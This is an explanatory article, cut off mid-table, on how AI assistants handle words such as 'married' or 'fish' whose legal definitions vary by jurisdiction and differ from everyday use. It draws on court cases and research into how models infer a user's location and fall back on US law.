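# How AI assistants should handle words whose legal definition differs from place to place and from everyday use

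## Why one word can have several correct definitions

A legal definition is the meaning that a statute or a court gives a word for stated purposes. Many everyday words have legal definitions, including "sex", "employee" and "marriage". These definitions differ from country to country, sometimes between statutes within a country, and often from what an ordinary speaker would expect. AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions containing these words for people all over the world, often without knowing where the person asking lives. An assistant has to determine which meaning applies before it can answer.

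Suppose someone whose only wedding was a religious ceremony asks an assistant, "Am I married?" In the everyday sense, the answer may well be yes, because the couple made promises in front of witnesses and their families regard them as husband and wife. Under English law, the answer can be no. If the couple had held the same ceremony in a country where it has legal effect, the answer could be yes, with legal rights attached. All three answers are correct, and the question doesn't show which one the person needs.

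The English answer comes from a dispute between Nasreen Akhter and Mohammed Shabaz Khan, who had a nikah, an Islamic marriage ceremony, at a London restaurant in December 1998. They knew it had no legal effect and meant to hold a civil ceremony afterwards, but never did. They had four children and separated in 2016. When Akhter petitioned for divorce, Khan replied that they had never been legally married. The first judge held that the marriage was void, which meant Akhter could obtain a decree of nullity and then ask the court for financial provision. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Its *Media Summary* (2020) describes the nikah as a "non-qualifying ceremony", which does not create even a void marriage and so does not allow a financial claim. The title of Sandberg's *Unregistered Religious Marriages are neither Valid nor Void* states the result. Even within one legal system, then, "not validly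 married" covers two situations with very different consequences for the person asking.

### Three kinds of gap

The clearest differences are between legal and everyday definitions. In 2018 conservation groups petitioned California's Fish and Game Commission to list four species of bumble bee as endangered. The state's Endangered Species Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant", but doesn't mention insects. However, the Act is part of the Fish and Game Code, and section 45 of the code defines "fish" to include invertebrates. The Commission accepted the bees as candidates for listing, and a group of farming associations sued and won. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022). The court acknowledged that people commonly understand fish to live in water, but held that the Legislature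 had used the word as a term of art, so a bumble bee can count as a fish when California lists endangered species.

In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables, following everyday speech rather than botany. The Nix family had imported tomatoes from the West Indies in 1886, and the collector of customs at New York charged them the 10 per cent duty on vegetables. Fruit was free of duty, so the importers sued. In the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Gray granted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine. But he wrote that "in the common language of the people" it is a vegetable, because people eat it with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. The case shows that a word's ordinary meaning (what competent speakers usually understand by it, also called its plain meaning) can differ from its scientific meaning, and that a court will sometimes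 adopt the ordinary one as the law.

Legal definitions also differ between countries, and the tomato is again an example. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001), which governs jams, jellies and marmalades, counts tomatoes as fruit, along with carrots, sweet potatoes and the edible parts of rhubarb stalks. An importer in New York in 1886 and a jam maker in France today would get opposite but legally correct answers to the question "Is a tomato a fruit?" Some of the difference arises because a customs tariff and a set of rules about jam serve different purposes.

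Users are least likely to suspect that a word's definition can differ between two provisions in force in the same place. In the bees case, the farming associations pointed to other sections of the Fish and Game Code that list amphibians, mollusks and crustaceans alongside fish. Those extra words would be redundant if "fish" covered all of those animals throughout the code. The judges declined to decide what "fish" means in those other sections because the appeal concerned only the Endangered Species Act. "Fish" therefore includes bees in one chapter of the code, but it is still undecided whether it includes frogs in another. An assistant that knows a user is in California still needs to know which provision the question is about.

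### How a legal definition comes about

A legislature can most directly give a word its own legal meaning through a definition clause, a provision that states what the word means. Section 45, which defines "fish", is one. Before 1969 it covered wild fish, mollusks and crustaceans. That year the Legislature added amphibians and invertebrates, a category that was applied to bees half a century later. State agencies supported the change because they wanted to control the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms.

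A legal definition can still leave a word's meaning in dispute, because people may read the words in the definition differently. The two sides in the bees case disagreed about whether "invertebrate" in section 45's definition of "fish" meant any invertebrate or only those that live in water. The trial judge thought it clearly meant only aquatic ones. The appeal judges found the clause ambiguous and used its history to settle the meaning. In 1980 the Commission had listed the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land, as a rare animal, and it could have done so only by treating the snail as a "fish". When the Legislature replaced the old endangered-species law in 1984, it expressly kept the existing listings. The judges reasoned that a legislature that accepted a land snail as a fish could not have limited the word to aquatic animals.

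California's Attorney General had concluded the opposite in 1998, that insects could not be listed, and the state's own wildlife department had at times taken the same view. The judges gave these opinions little weight because officials formed them years after 1984, and the question was what the Legislature intended then. The California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that this was neither an endorsement nor a rejection, because she expected some people to misread it as a finding by her court that bees are fish. The ruling stood, but her court could still disagree with it in a later case, and she noted that the Legislature could amend the statute in the meantime.

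When the legislature has not defined a word, a court has to interpret it, as in *Nix*. The Court first looked for evidence that "fruit" or "vegetables" had a special meaning in trade, but two witnesses who had each sold fruit and vegetables for 30 years testified in effect that the words had none. The Court then relied on their ordinary meaning, which judges are taken to know without proof. Counsel had read out dictionary entries for "fruit", "tomato", "pea", "cabbage" and other words, but Justice Gray treated them only as aids to the court's memory, not as evidence. An assistant that settles a legal question by quoting a dictionary therefore gives the entry more weight than the Court did.

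Lawmakers also use deeming rules, which treat a thing as something it is not. The jam directive, for example, says that "for the purposes of this Directive", carrots and certain other foods "are considered to be fruit". The rule works even if nobody believes that a carrot is a fruit. Under the directive, producers may use the name "jam" only for products that meet its description, which requires the pulp or purée of fruit, as a general rule at least 350 grams for every kilogram of jam. Without the deeming rule, a maker of carrot jam could not call it jam. The rule matters only for labelling and composition.

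### Why every definition has a scope

The scope of a definition is the statute, purpose and period for which it holds. Every legal definition has a scope because lawmakers define words to make particular rules work, and a meaning that suits one set of rules may not suit another. The jam directive counts carrots as fruit only for the purposes of its own rules, so it doesn't change how a grocer should classify them. The directive also does not cover all jam, because Article 1 excludes products intended for making biscuits, pastries and fine bakery wares.

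Statutes differ in how strictly they limit where a definition applies. Section 2 of the Fish and Game Code applies the general definitions, including that of "fish", throughout the code "unless the provisions or the context otherwise requires", which leaves courts room to find exceptions. The California Legislature's *AB 1319*, a 2025 act that amended the same code, is stricter. It defines "federally listed species" "for the purposes of this section only", and the term covers species that had a certain status under federal law on January 1, 2025. A reader could quote that definition accurately and still misapply it by using it in the next section or for a species that gained the status a year later.

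Court definitions also have limits, though these are harder to see because they aren't set out in a clause. Justice Gray framed the question in *Nix* as whether tomatoes, "considered as provisions", were fruit or vegetables within the meaning of the tariff act of 1883. The decision settled a customs duty on food but did not fix the meaning of "fruit" for American law in general.

### Jurisdiction and governing law

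A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Jurisdictions overlap, so a resident of Los Angeles lives under city, state and federal rules. The level that matters depends on the question. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of how often language models invent law when answering legal queries, specified its three locations down to the city because local rules can decide a question about planning or a traffic violation.

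The governing law is the law that decides a given question, and it need not be the law of the place where the user is. Akhter and Khan lived for some years in Dubai, yet the English courts asked whether their London ceremony met the requirements of English law. A contract can also specify a law other than the user's local law. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of several AI services and found that DeepSeek's applied Chinese law alone, wherever the consumer lived, while the other providers' terms acknowledged the consumer's local law. A court in the consumer's own country might not give DeepSeek's clause full effect, but a French user who asks what a word in those terms means cannot assume that French law defines it.

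### What an assistant knows about its user

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages from OpenAI, the developer who built the application, the user, and tools such as web search. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI revised in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a message has no separate field for the user's location, so the model can learn it only from the content of the messages. For instance, a housing charity in Scotland could state that all its users rent homes in Scotland in its system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the organization running an assistant places before the conversation.

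How much information an assistant receives about a user's location depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. OpenAI says it does this to improve local results such as restaurants, news and weather. Sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default. ChatGPT may also use saved memories, such as a past mention of living in San Francisco. Any of these sources can mislead. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place, can distort the estimate, and a memory may be out of date if the user has moved. Other services pass on far less. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai relays questions to models from several companies. According to DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?*, it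 adds the date, the user's time zone and the region's usual units of measurement to each request. A time zone may help narrow down the user's country, but several countries can share one.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". The question "Am I married?" is underspecified because its correct answer depends on a fact the user has not given. The assistant's response then depends largely on its defaults, which OpenAI describes as its "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference.

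Training shapes those defaults. Developers train a model on a large amount of text, then adjust it using example conversations and scores for its answers. If the examples mostly concern American users, or the people and programs scoring the answers reward confident ones based on American law, the model can learn to assume American law without anyone having written such a rule. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour the company did not intend. An answer that applies one jurisdiction's rules without saying so is a silent default, and researchers now test for it. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer information-seeking questions, treats the jurisdiction as unknown unless the query contains a cue, such as the name of a US state or a mention of Britain's NHS. Without a cue, an answer that presents US employment law as universal fails unless it prominently flags that the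 rules are American or prompts the user to check local ones. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the language of the question can also affect which jurisdiction's rules a model assumes.

Developers can choose from three broad policies. An assistant can infer the user's location from the available clues and apply the legal definition in force there, so a person apparently in London who asks "Am I married?" gets the answer under English law. It can first ask a clarifying question, such as where the ceremony took place. Or it can use the everyday meaning and tell the person that they are married in the usual sense of the word.

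## Deciding whether the legal meaning matters

When a message contains a word like "married", the assistant should first decide whether the legal meaning matters. A workable test is whether a right, duty, payment, penalty or official form depends on the word. If so, the assistant needs the legal definition, and so must know which law applies. Otherwise the everyday meaning is enough, and the user's location makes little difference.

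Judges follow a similar rule when they read statutes. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes the version by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner, in which words have their everyday meanings unless the context points to a technical sense. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) quotes their statement that "when the law is the subject, ordinary legal meaning is to be expected". For an assistant, though, it is safer to consider what the user will do with the answer than to rely on the subject of the message. A question about a wedding can have legal consequences without mentioning the law, and a history essay can discuss marriage law without affecting anyone's rights.

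### Six requests with the same word

| Request | What turns on "married" | Meaning the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice: "My husband died without a will. We only had a religious wedding. Do I inherit?" | A right to property | Legal, under the law that governs the inheritance |
| Form: "Do I tick 'married' or 'single' on this visa application?" | An official form, and perhaps a penalty for a false statement | Legal, as the authority that issued the form defines it |
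| School essay: "Why did some people marry so young in Shakespeare's time?" | Nothing | Everyday, with the customs of the period |
| Novel: "Write a scene where my two characters get married on a beach at midnight." | Nothing | Everyday |
| News summary: "Summarise this article about a couple whose marriage a court refused to recognise." | Nothing for the user, but the story is about legal status | The meaning the court used |
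| Casual talk: "We've been married ten years today! Any gift ideas?" | Nothing | Everyday |

The news summary is the least obvious case, because the user has nothing at stake but a summary in everyday terms could still get the story wrong. Reporting only that Akhter and Khan "weren't really married" would leave out the distinction that decided whether Akhter could claim money. An essay on the history of marriage law would need the same care. The novel's author may want the wedding to be legally plausible, especially if the plot depends on an inheritance, but the assistant can leave that choice to them.

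Whether the legal meaning matters can change during a conversation. If someone looking for an anniversary present then asks whether their spouse can join their health insurance, a payment now depends on the legal meaning of "spouse". The assistant can't keep using the everyday meaning just because it was right two messages earlier.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can err by explaining the law when the user meant a word in its everyday sense. Someone celebrating ten years of marriage doesn't need a paragraph on registration requirements, and may take it as a suggestion that the marriage is invalid. One such reply does little harm, but people use words like "married", "employee" and "family" constantly. If an assistant adds a legal warning every time, its users will learn to skip the warnings, including any that matter.

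The opposite error is to rely on a word's everyday meaning when money or status depends on its legal one. If the assistant tells the widow in the first request that of course she was his wife, she may assume that she inherits and miss the deadline for another claim. She would have no reason to check, because nothing in the reply suggests that "wife" has a separate legal meaning.

People appear willing to act on what a model tells them about the law. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports three experiments that compared legal advice from a model with advice from lawyers. Participants could tell the two apart but still favoured the model's advice, even though it was harder to read, averaging 72 on the Lix readability index against 57 for the lawyers' advice (a higher score means harder text).

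Overlooking a legal meaning that matters usually does much more harm than raising one that doesn't, which is a reason to lean towards the legal meaning in doubtful cases. The assistant can do this without lecturing by answering in everyday terms and adding one sentence saying that the legal position may differ. Whether it should then ask for the user's location or assume one is a separate decision.

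### Plain meaning as a general default

A developer could skip the test and have the assistant use the everyday meaning of every word unless the user asks for the legal one. This policy is predictable, because people who ask the same question get the same answer wherever they are. The assistant also doesn't have to guess where the user is.

It also seems to match how most people read, and many American judges likewise start with a word's ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested during argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Judges who favour ordinary meaning argue that people should be able to rely on the law as they would naturally understand it.

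The main objection is that the policy fails where the stakes are high. It gives the right answer to the novelist and the couple celebrating their anniversary, who were unlikely to come to any harm, but the wrong answer to the widow. Legislatures often define a word so that a rule covers more or less than it would in everyday use, and a plain-meaning answer will miss every such definition. California's legislature, for example, defined "fish" to include invertebrates.

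People also don't read legal texts quite the way the policy assumes. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) reports five studies of how the public understands legal language. The studies found that ordinary people pay attention to the kind of text they are reading, regularly take phrases in a law to have technical legal meanings, and defer to legal experts about what those phrases mean. The paper concludes that judges who want to be faithful to ordinary readers should often look beyond ordinary meaning, and it proposes a presumption of legal meaning. This suggests that a user who pastes in a clause from a statute probably expects the legal sense. The studies were about legal texts, so they don't weaken the case for everyday meaning in casual talk.

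Ordinary usage also varies, so the policy depends on location more than it first appears. "Public school" means a state school to most Americans and a kind of fee-paying school in England. Purushothama and colleagues define ordinary meaning by reference to speakers of American English, which is reasonable for American courts but not for a worldwide product. Trades and communities have their own usage too. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, defend using language models to interpret contracts but accept that the method can fail when the parties don't share the majority's usage. One of their examples is a Swiss buyer and a New York seller who disagreed about whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also included stewing fowl. For some words, such as "woman", even speakers in the same town dispute the ordinary meaning.

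*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what can happen when a model settles such a dispute by itself. The authors use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations and the model produces only one. They mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue because a state law prohibited books depicting "sex acts". People and institutions also settle on single meanings, but the authors think models differ because they are so easy to consult that one reading can spread across many decisions, users tend to treat a polished reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for contesting it. They acknowledge that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful at all, which is much easier to accept for the beach wedding than for a school library.

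Plain meaning is therefore a good default for requests where nothing turns on the word, and a poor one for everything else.

### Can models report ordinary meaning?

Even this narrower default works only if the model can identify a word's ordinary meaning. A fluent model can use a word naturally in a story fairly easily, but reporting how most people would apply it to an unusual case is harder. A legal question sometimes depends on this, because a court may fall back on ordinary meaning when a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, as the Supreme Court did with tomatoes.

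Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell, whose insurance policy used the word, had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces Newsom's account, in which both sides argued over whether this work was landscaping in the ordinary sense. Newsom found no single criterion in dictionaries that settled the question, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT, and thought its explanation "less nutty than I had feared".

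Newsom set out the idea in a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind later courts. He argued mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of writing, from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about whether someone threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained". Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes how he put the same query to models several times to see whether the answers changed. He recommended that models supplement the traditional tools, not replace them.

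Scholars were trying similar things. McAdams and Engel tested GPT's answers about the meaning of statutory terms and found that some ways of asking failed. Asking about beliefs and having the model reply on a graded scale worked best. Their result suggested that the wording of the question could matter as much as the word in dispute.

#### The insurance experiment

Purushothama and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English had judged whether the policy covered the loss. Each dispute received about 30 judgments. In one dispute, Steve's policy covers "car accessories" and an accident damages his GPS device. The researchers gave every dispute to GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. Each time, they told the model to consider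 how ordinary speakers of English would understand the key term.

The researchers asked each question in nine ways, keeping the facts the same. In the simplest version, they asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the two options, added a "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered choices labelled A and B. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" (or to A and B) as the first word of its answer.

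When the question was worded most plainly, three models each gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, and another three each did so in at least 127. The researchers compare these models to stopped clocks. Out of 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Someone with a stake in the result could therefore rephrase the question until the model gave the answer they wanted, which the researchers call "prompt shopping".

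That figure makes the better models look worse than they were. One of the nine wordings asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which the researchers admit is difficult even for people. GPT-4's nine answers were unanimous in only five of the 138 disputes, but at least seven of them agreed in 125. A judge or an ordinary user would probably use the plain wording, which was the least likely to produce an odd verdict.

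The mismatch between the models' answers and people's is harder to explain away. GPT-4 did best. On the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied (an R² of 0.60). The largest instruction-tuned Llama model reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.3. Even when the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "yes" and "no", GPT-4 matched the majority in only 83 per cent of disputes. Answering "covered" every time would have matched 61 per cent. One of GPT-4's worst mismatches involved a sculptor's bathtub full of paint, which cracks and leaks through the floor. The policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy applied.

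#### Replies and newer results

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers chose most of them for their limited training beyond the first stage, to test Newsom's claim that reading a vast amount of text is enough. The results are strong evidence against that claim but weaker evidence against current assistants. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and two co-authors from the original team's circle collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording, which suggests that better models have fixed much of the instability, but its answers still did not track human opinion closely.

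Some researchers read similar numbers more favourably. In a 2025 study that Purushothama and colleagues discuss, Eric Martínez used terms from real American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of them, or 83 per cent where the laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track that consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues roughly agree with him about the error rate but disagree about what to compare it with. They reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

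Arbel and Hoffman make the same point against Jonathan Choi, who rephrased each of five contract disputes 2,000 times and found models unstable. They calculate from Choi's figures that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 per cent of rephrasings in two of the disputes, but in between 28 and 52 per cent in the two least stable. Choi had also asked people and models about everyday classifications, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and the three models were 20 to 24 points away. A model is therefore about as good a guide to public opinion as one randomly chosen person. That is a fair defence against the charge that models are uniquely erratic, but a user who asks what most people think wants a better guide than one person's opinion.

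Asking a model to simulate many survey respondents may work better than asking it for a verdict. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play demographically realistic versions of the 2,835 people who took part in Tobia's 2020 survey on the word "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. Kruse also proposes an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt, which would make prompt shopping harder. However, the study tested only one word, and the survey had been public for years before the test, so the method may not work for a word that nobody has surveyed.

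Researchers also disagree about whether these answers can be marked right or wrong. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth to test a model against. Arbel and Hoffman tried to create a ground truth by hiding terms from real contracts and asking people and models to predict them. Laypeople recovered about half, experienced lawyers 59 per cent and models 88 per cent. This shows that models can work out what two parties probably agreed, which is different from identifying how the public understands a word. Surveys come closer to measuring public understanding, though Lee and Mouritsen deny that they give privileged access to what people know about their language.

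A model's answers about what is ordinary may also reflect some law. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical judgments on 25 legal matters. About half of the people gave the "reasonable" quantity and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's but agreed with one another much more. Nearly all the models put reasonable notice from a landlord at 24 hours. For the detention of an immigrant awaiting removal, the median was 10 days among people and 90 among models. Both of the models' figures resemble American rules, since California presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable and federal law sets a 90-day removal period. The study didn't test where the numbers came from, but a model trained on such rules could present one jurisdiction's law as common sense. *The Generative Reasonable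 Person* (2025) provides evidence the other way. Most of the eight models it tested answered questions about consumer contracts more like laypeople than like legal professionals.

The legal meaning matters little for the novelist and the couple with an anniversary, because the assistant only has to use the word as people normally do. It matters for someone like Snell, whose insurance claim depends on an undefined word. An assistant can tell him how it thinks most people would read "landscaping", but it should add that readers may differ and that a court could decide otherwise.

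## Working out which law applies

Once an assistant has decided that the legal meaning matters, it usually has to infer which jurisdiction's definition applies, using clues from the user's message and from the product.

### Signals of jurisdiction

The table lists seven signals from most to least reliable. The order is a judgement because each available study covers only one or two of them.

| Signal | Example | How it misleads |
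|---|---|---|
| A stated place | "I rent a flat in Leeds" | The user may mention a place that has no bearing on the question, and some places share a name, such as Georgia |
| A named agency, statute or form | "HMRC", "my W-2" | Countries reuse names (Canada and India both have an Income Tax Act), and people repeat foreign terms they have read |
| The operator's system prompt | "All our users rent homes in Scotland" | It describes the expected customers, and this user may be an exception |
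| Saved memory | "Lives in San Francisco" | The user may have moved, or may be asking for a relative elsewhere |
| Device or network location | An IP address in Madrid | It shows where the device is, or where a VPN makes it appear to be |
| Currency and spelling | "$", "labour" | Many countries share each of them |
| Language | A question in Spanish | Most widely spoken languages cross borders, and migrants often write in their first language |

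People usually mention a place because it bears on their question, but the model still has to use it. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. Models sometimes gave the American answer even when the researchers named another country. Among models that were right more than 70 per cent of the time, American answers made up a larger share of the mistakes in the more accurate models.

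The name of an agency or form shows which law applies nearly as well as the name of a place. A legal term is weaker evidence, because a Canadian who has been reading American advice may ask about "at-will employment", the US doctrine that lets either side end a job without giving a reason. An assistant that takes the phrase as proof that the user is American won't give the useful reply, which is that the doctrine doesn't apply in Canada.

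Operators can supply a location through a tool's settings as well as through the system prompt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers give its web search tool a user's approximate city, region, country and time zone. The sample code in its documentation uses San Francisco, so a developer who copied it unchanged would localise every user's searches to California.

Saved memory ranks above device location because most legal definitions depend on where someone lives, works or married, rather than on where their phone is today. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on requests whose best answer depends on something the user revealed in an earlier chat. In one example, a user asks which of "our banks" pays the best interest, having previously mentioned being on a panel of community leaders from Bengaluru. Another language model judged whether each answer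 suited the user, using a written rubric. For requests that depended on location, about 10 per cent of answers suited the user when the model saw only the request, 83 per cent when it was also given the revealing chat, and 99.7 per cent when it was told the place outright.

An assistant has to find that chat first, but the usual search methods look for conversations on similar topics, and a chat about a panel doesn't resemble a question about savings. On the requests that depended on age, place or religion, the best search system put the right chat among its top five results only 3 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately chose revealing chats that were unlike the request, so search should work better in ordinary use. Still, a saved note such as "lives in India" is much more dependable than a hint in an old conversation.

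Currency, spelling and similar hints are weak individually but stronger together. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations containing hints such as a French shop's website or a national phone number format. The best model in each of four families named the right country about 80 per cent of the time after one hint, and almost always after two. Yet the same models often gave temperatures or prices in units that people in that country don't use. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely fixed this in the bigger ones. An assistant may likewise recognise that a user is British and still answer a legal question with American law.

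In those conversations every hint pointed to the same country, but a real message might combine British spelling with a price in dollars. Writing style may also be becoming less informative. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that groups of writers had become more alike, moving towards American English norms, and that British English had shifted as well. It measured features such as sentence structure, not spelling.

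Language comes last because it rarely identifies one country. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked questions in languages other than English without naming a place, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, although it was correct for the countries concerned only 26 per cent of the time. Many of those responses also gave the local answer, but in 6.5 per cent of responses the American fact replaced the local one. One model told someone asking in French that "the constitution" was signed on September 17, 1787. Models also favoured populous countries within a language, so Spanish speakers in Honduras and Bolivia fared worse than those in Mexico and Spain.

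### When the user's location does not settle the governing law

A contract can choose its governing law, as DeepSeek's terms do, and separately limit which courts may hear a dispute. *Terms of (Ab)Use* found that, of the providers it compared, only DeepSeek and the French company Mistral restricted where proceedings could take place. A clause that sends disputes to the courts of Paris therefore doesn't prove that French law defines the words in the contract, although contracts often choose the courts and law of the same place.

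Two countries' laws can apply to the same remote job. Suppose someone lives and works in Lisbon for a London company, under a contract that chooses English law. Under the European Union's Rome I Regulation, that choice can't deprive employees of mandatory protections in the law that would otherwise apply, which is normally the law of the country where they habitually work. Portuguese rules on dismissal could therefore protect this worker despite the contract. Working from Spain for a fortnight would not normally change this, even though every device signal would then indicate Spain.

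When the question is whether a couple are married, it is often more useful for the assistant to know where the wedding took place than where the user lives now. In English law, the formalities of a wedding are generally governed by the law of the country where it took place, and each person's freedom to marry by the law of their domicile (roughly, their permanent home). A London couple may therefore be married under English law if their nikah was valid in the country where they held it, whereas Akhter and Khan's ceremony in a London restaurant did not make them married.

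In a federal system, two definitions can apply to the same person at once. Edith Windsor and Thea Spyer lived in New York and married in Canada in 2007. New York recognised the marriage. But when Spyer died in 2009, a federal statute defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman, so the federal tax authority refused Windsor the estate tax exemption for surviving spouses. The US Supreme Court struck down that definition in *United States v. Windsor* (2013). Until then, an assistant given Windsor's address and place of marriage would still have needed to find out whether she was asking about state or federal law.

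It helps to identify the event or relationship that the rule concerns before looking for a place. For a job, the relevant place is usually where the person works, and for an inheritance it may be where the dead person was domiciled or where the property is. An assistant that finds the right place may still get the law wrong, because models sometimes invent legal authorities. *Place Matters* measured this problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

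### What models assume when nobody names a country

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (June 2026), Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh of Brown University examined how far models rely on language as a signal. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", in matching English and Chinese versions, and removed anything that would identify a country.

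They gave the prompts to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered under three conditions: with no system prompt, with one telling it to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with one telling it to give only one answer, its "single best response". This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labelled the answers by the country whose rules they mainly used.

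The table pools the paper's figures for all seven models. Each row covers 420 answers, and the figures are percentages.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other single place | Several places | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
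| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Single answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

The paper's abstract highlights two of these numbers: 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts used a US framework, and 53.3 per cent of answers to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. Both come from the condition that forced a single answer. That instruction tripled the US share for English prompts. With no added prompt, fewer than a quarter of English answers used US rules, and nearly half compared several places. The instruction made little difference for Chinese prompts because about half the answers already used a Chinese framework without it.

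The language of the prompt affected which country's legal framework the models used more than the developer's location did. With no added prompt, the American models used a US framework for 29.2 per cent of English prompts and a Chinese framework for 42.9 per cent of Chinese ones. For the Chinese models, the figures were 16.1 and 61.7 per cent. Under every condition, all seven models based more answers on Chinese rules when prompted in Chinese and more on American rules when prompted in English. A Chinese speaker living in Germany therefore has a particular reason to mention Germany in the prompt.

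Telling models to be direct and concise barely changed how often they assumed the United States, but demanding one answer changed it a great deal. A company that tells its assistant never to hedge may unintentionally be making it assume a jurisdiction without saying so.

The study has several limits. People seldom type noun phrases like these, and a real question usually contains more clues. One person labelled the full set, although a second coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 83.3 per cent of them. No label covered clarifying questions, so the results don't measure how often a model asked which country the user meant. An answer that began "In the United States" received the same label as one that applied American rules without saying so, although the two have very different consequences for a user. Wang and Suresh make no causal claim. The translated prompts may differ in more than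 language, and companies may add hidden instructions or localisation.

### US-centred answers to real questions

*WildSEEK*, which Tanise Ceron and colleagues published in August 2026, uses 3,077 English queries from real chatbot conversations collected between 2023 and 2025. The queries concern sensitive subjects such as health, money, religion and law. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with and without web search, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B without it.

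An answer fails the "US bias" criterion if the query gives no clue to the jurisdiction and the answer presents American rules as universal without a warning. A model judge looks for signs such as naming the Food and Drug Administration as the main authority or presenting "$250,000 insured" as a universal norm for bank deposits. An answer passes if its content applies everywhere, as biology does. One of the paper's examples is an answer to "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" that listed the US tax service, the Department of Agriculture and other American employers.

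The table gives the percentage of answers that failed. Factual queries have a short, verifiable answer, while analytical ones call for advice, comparison or judgement.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
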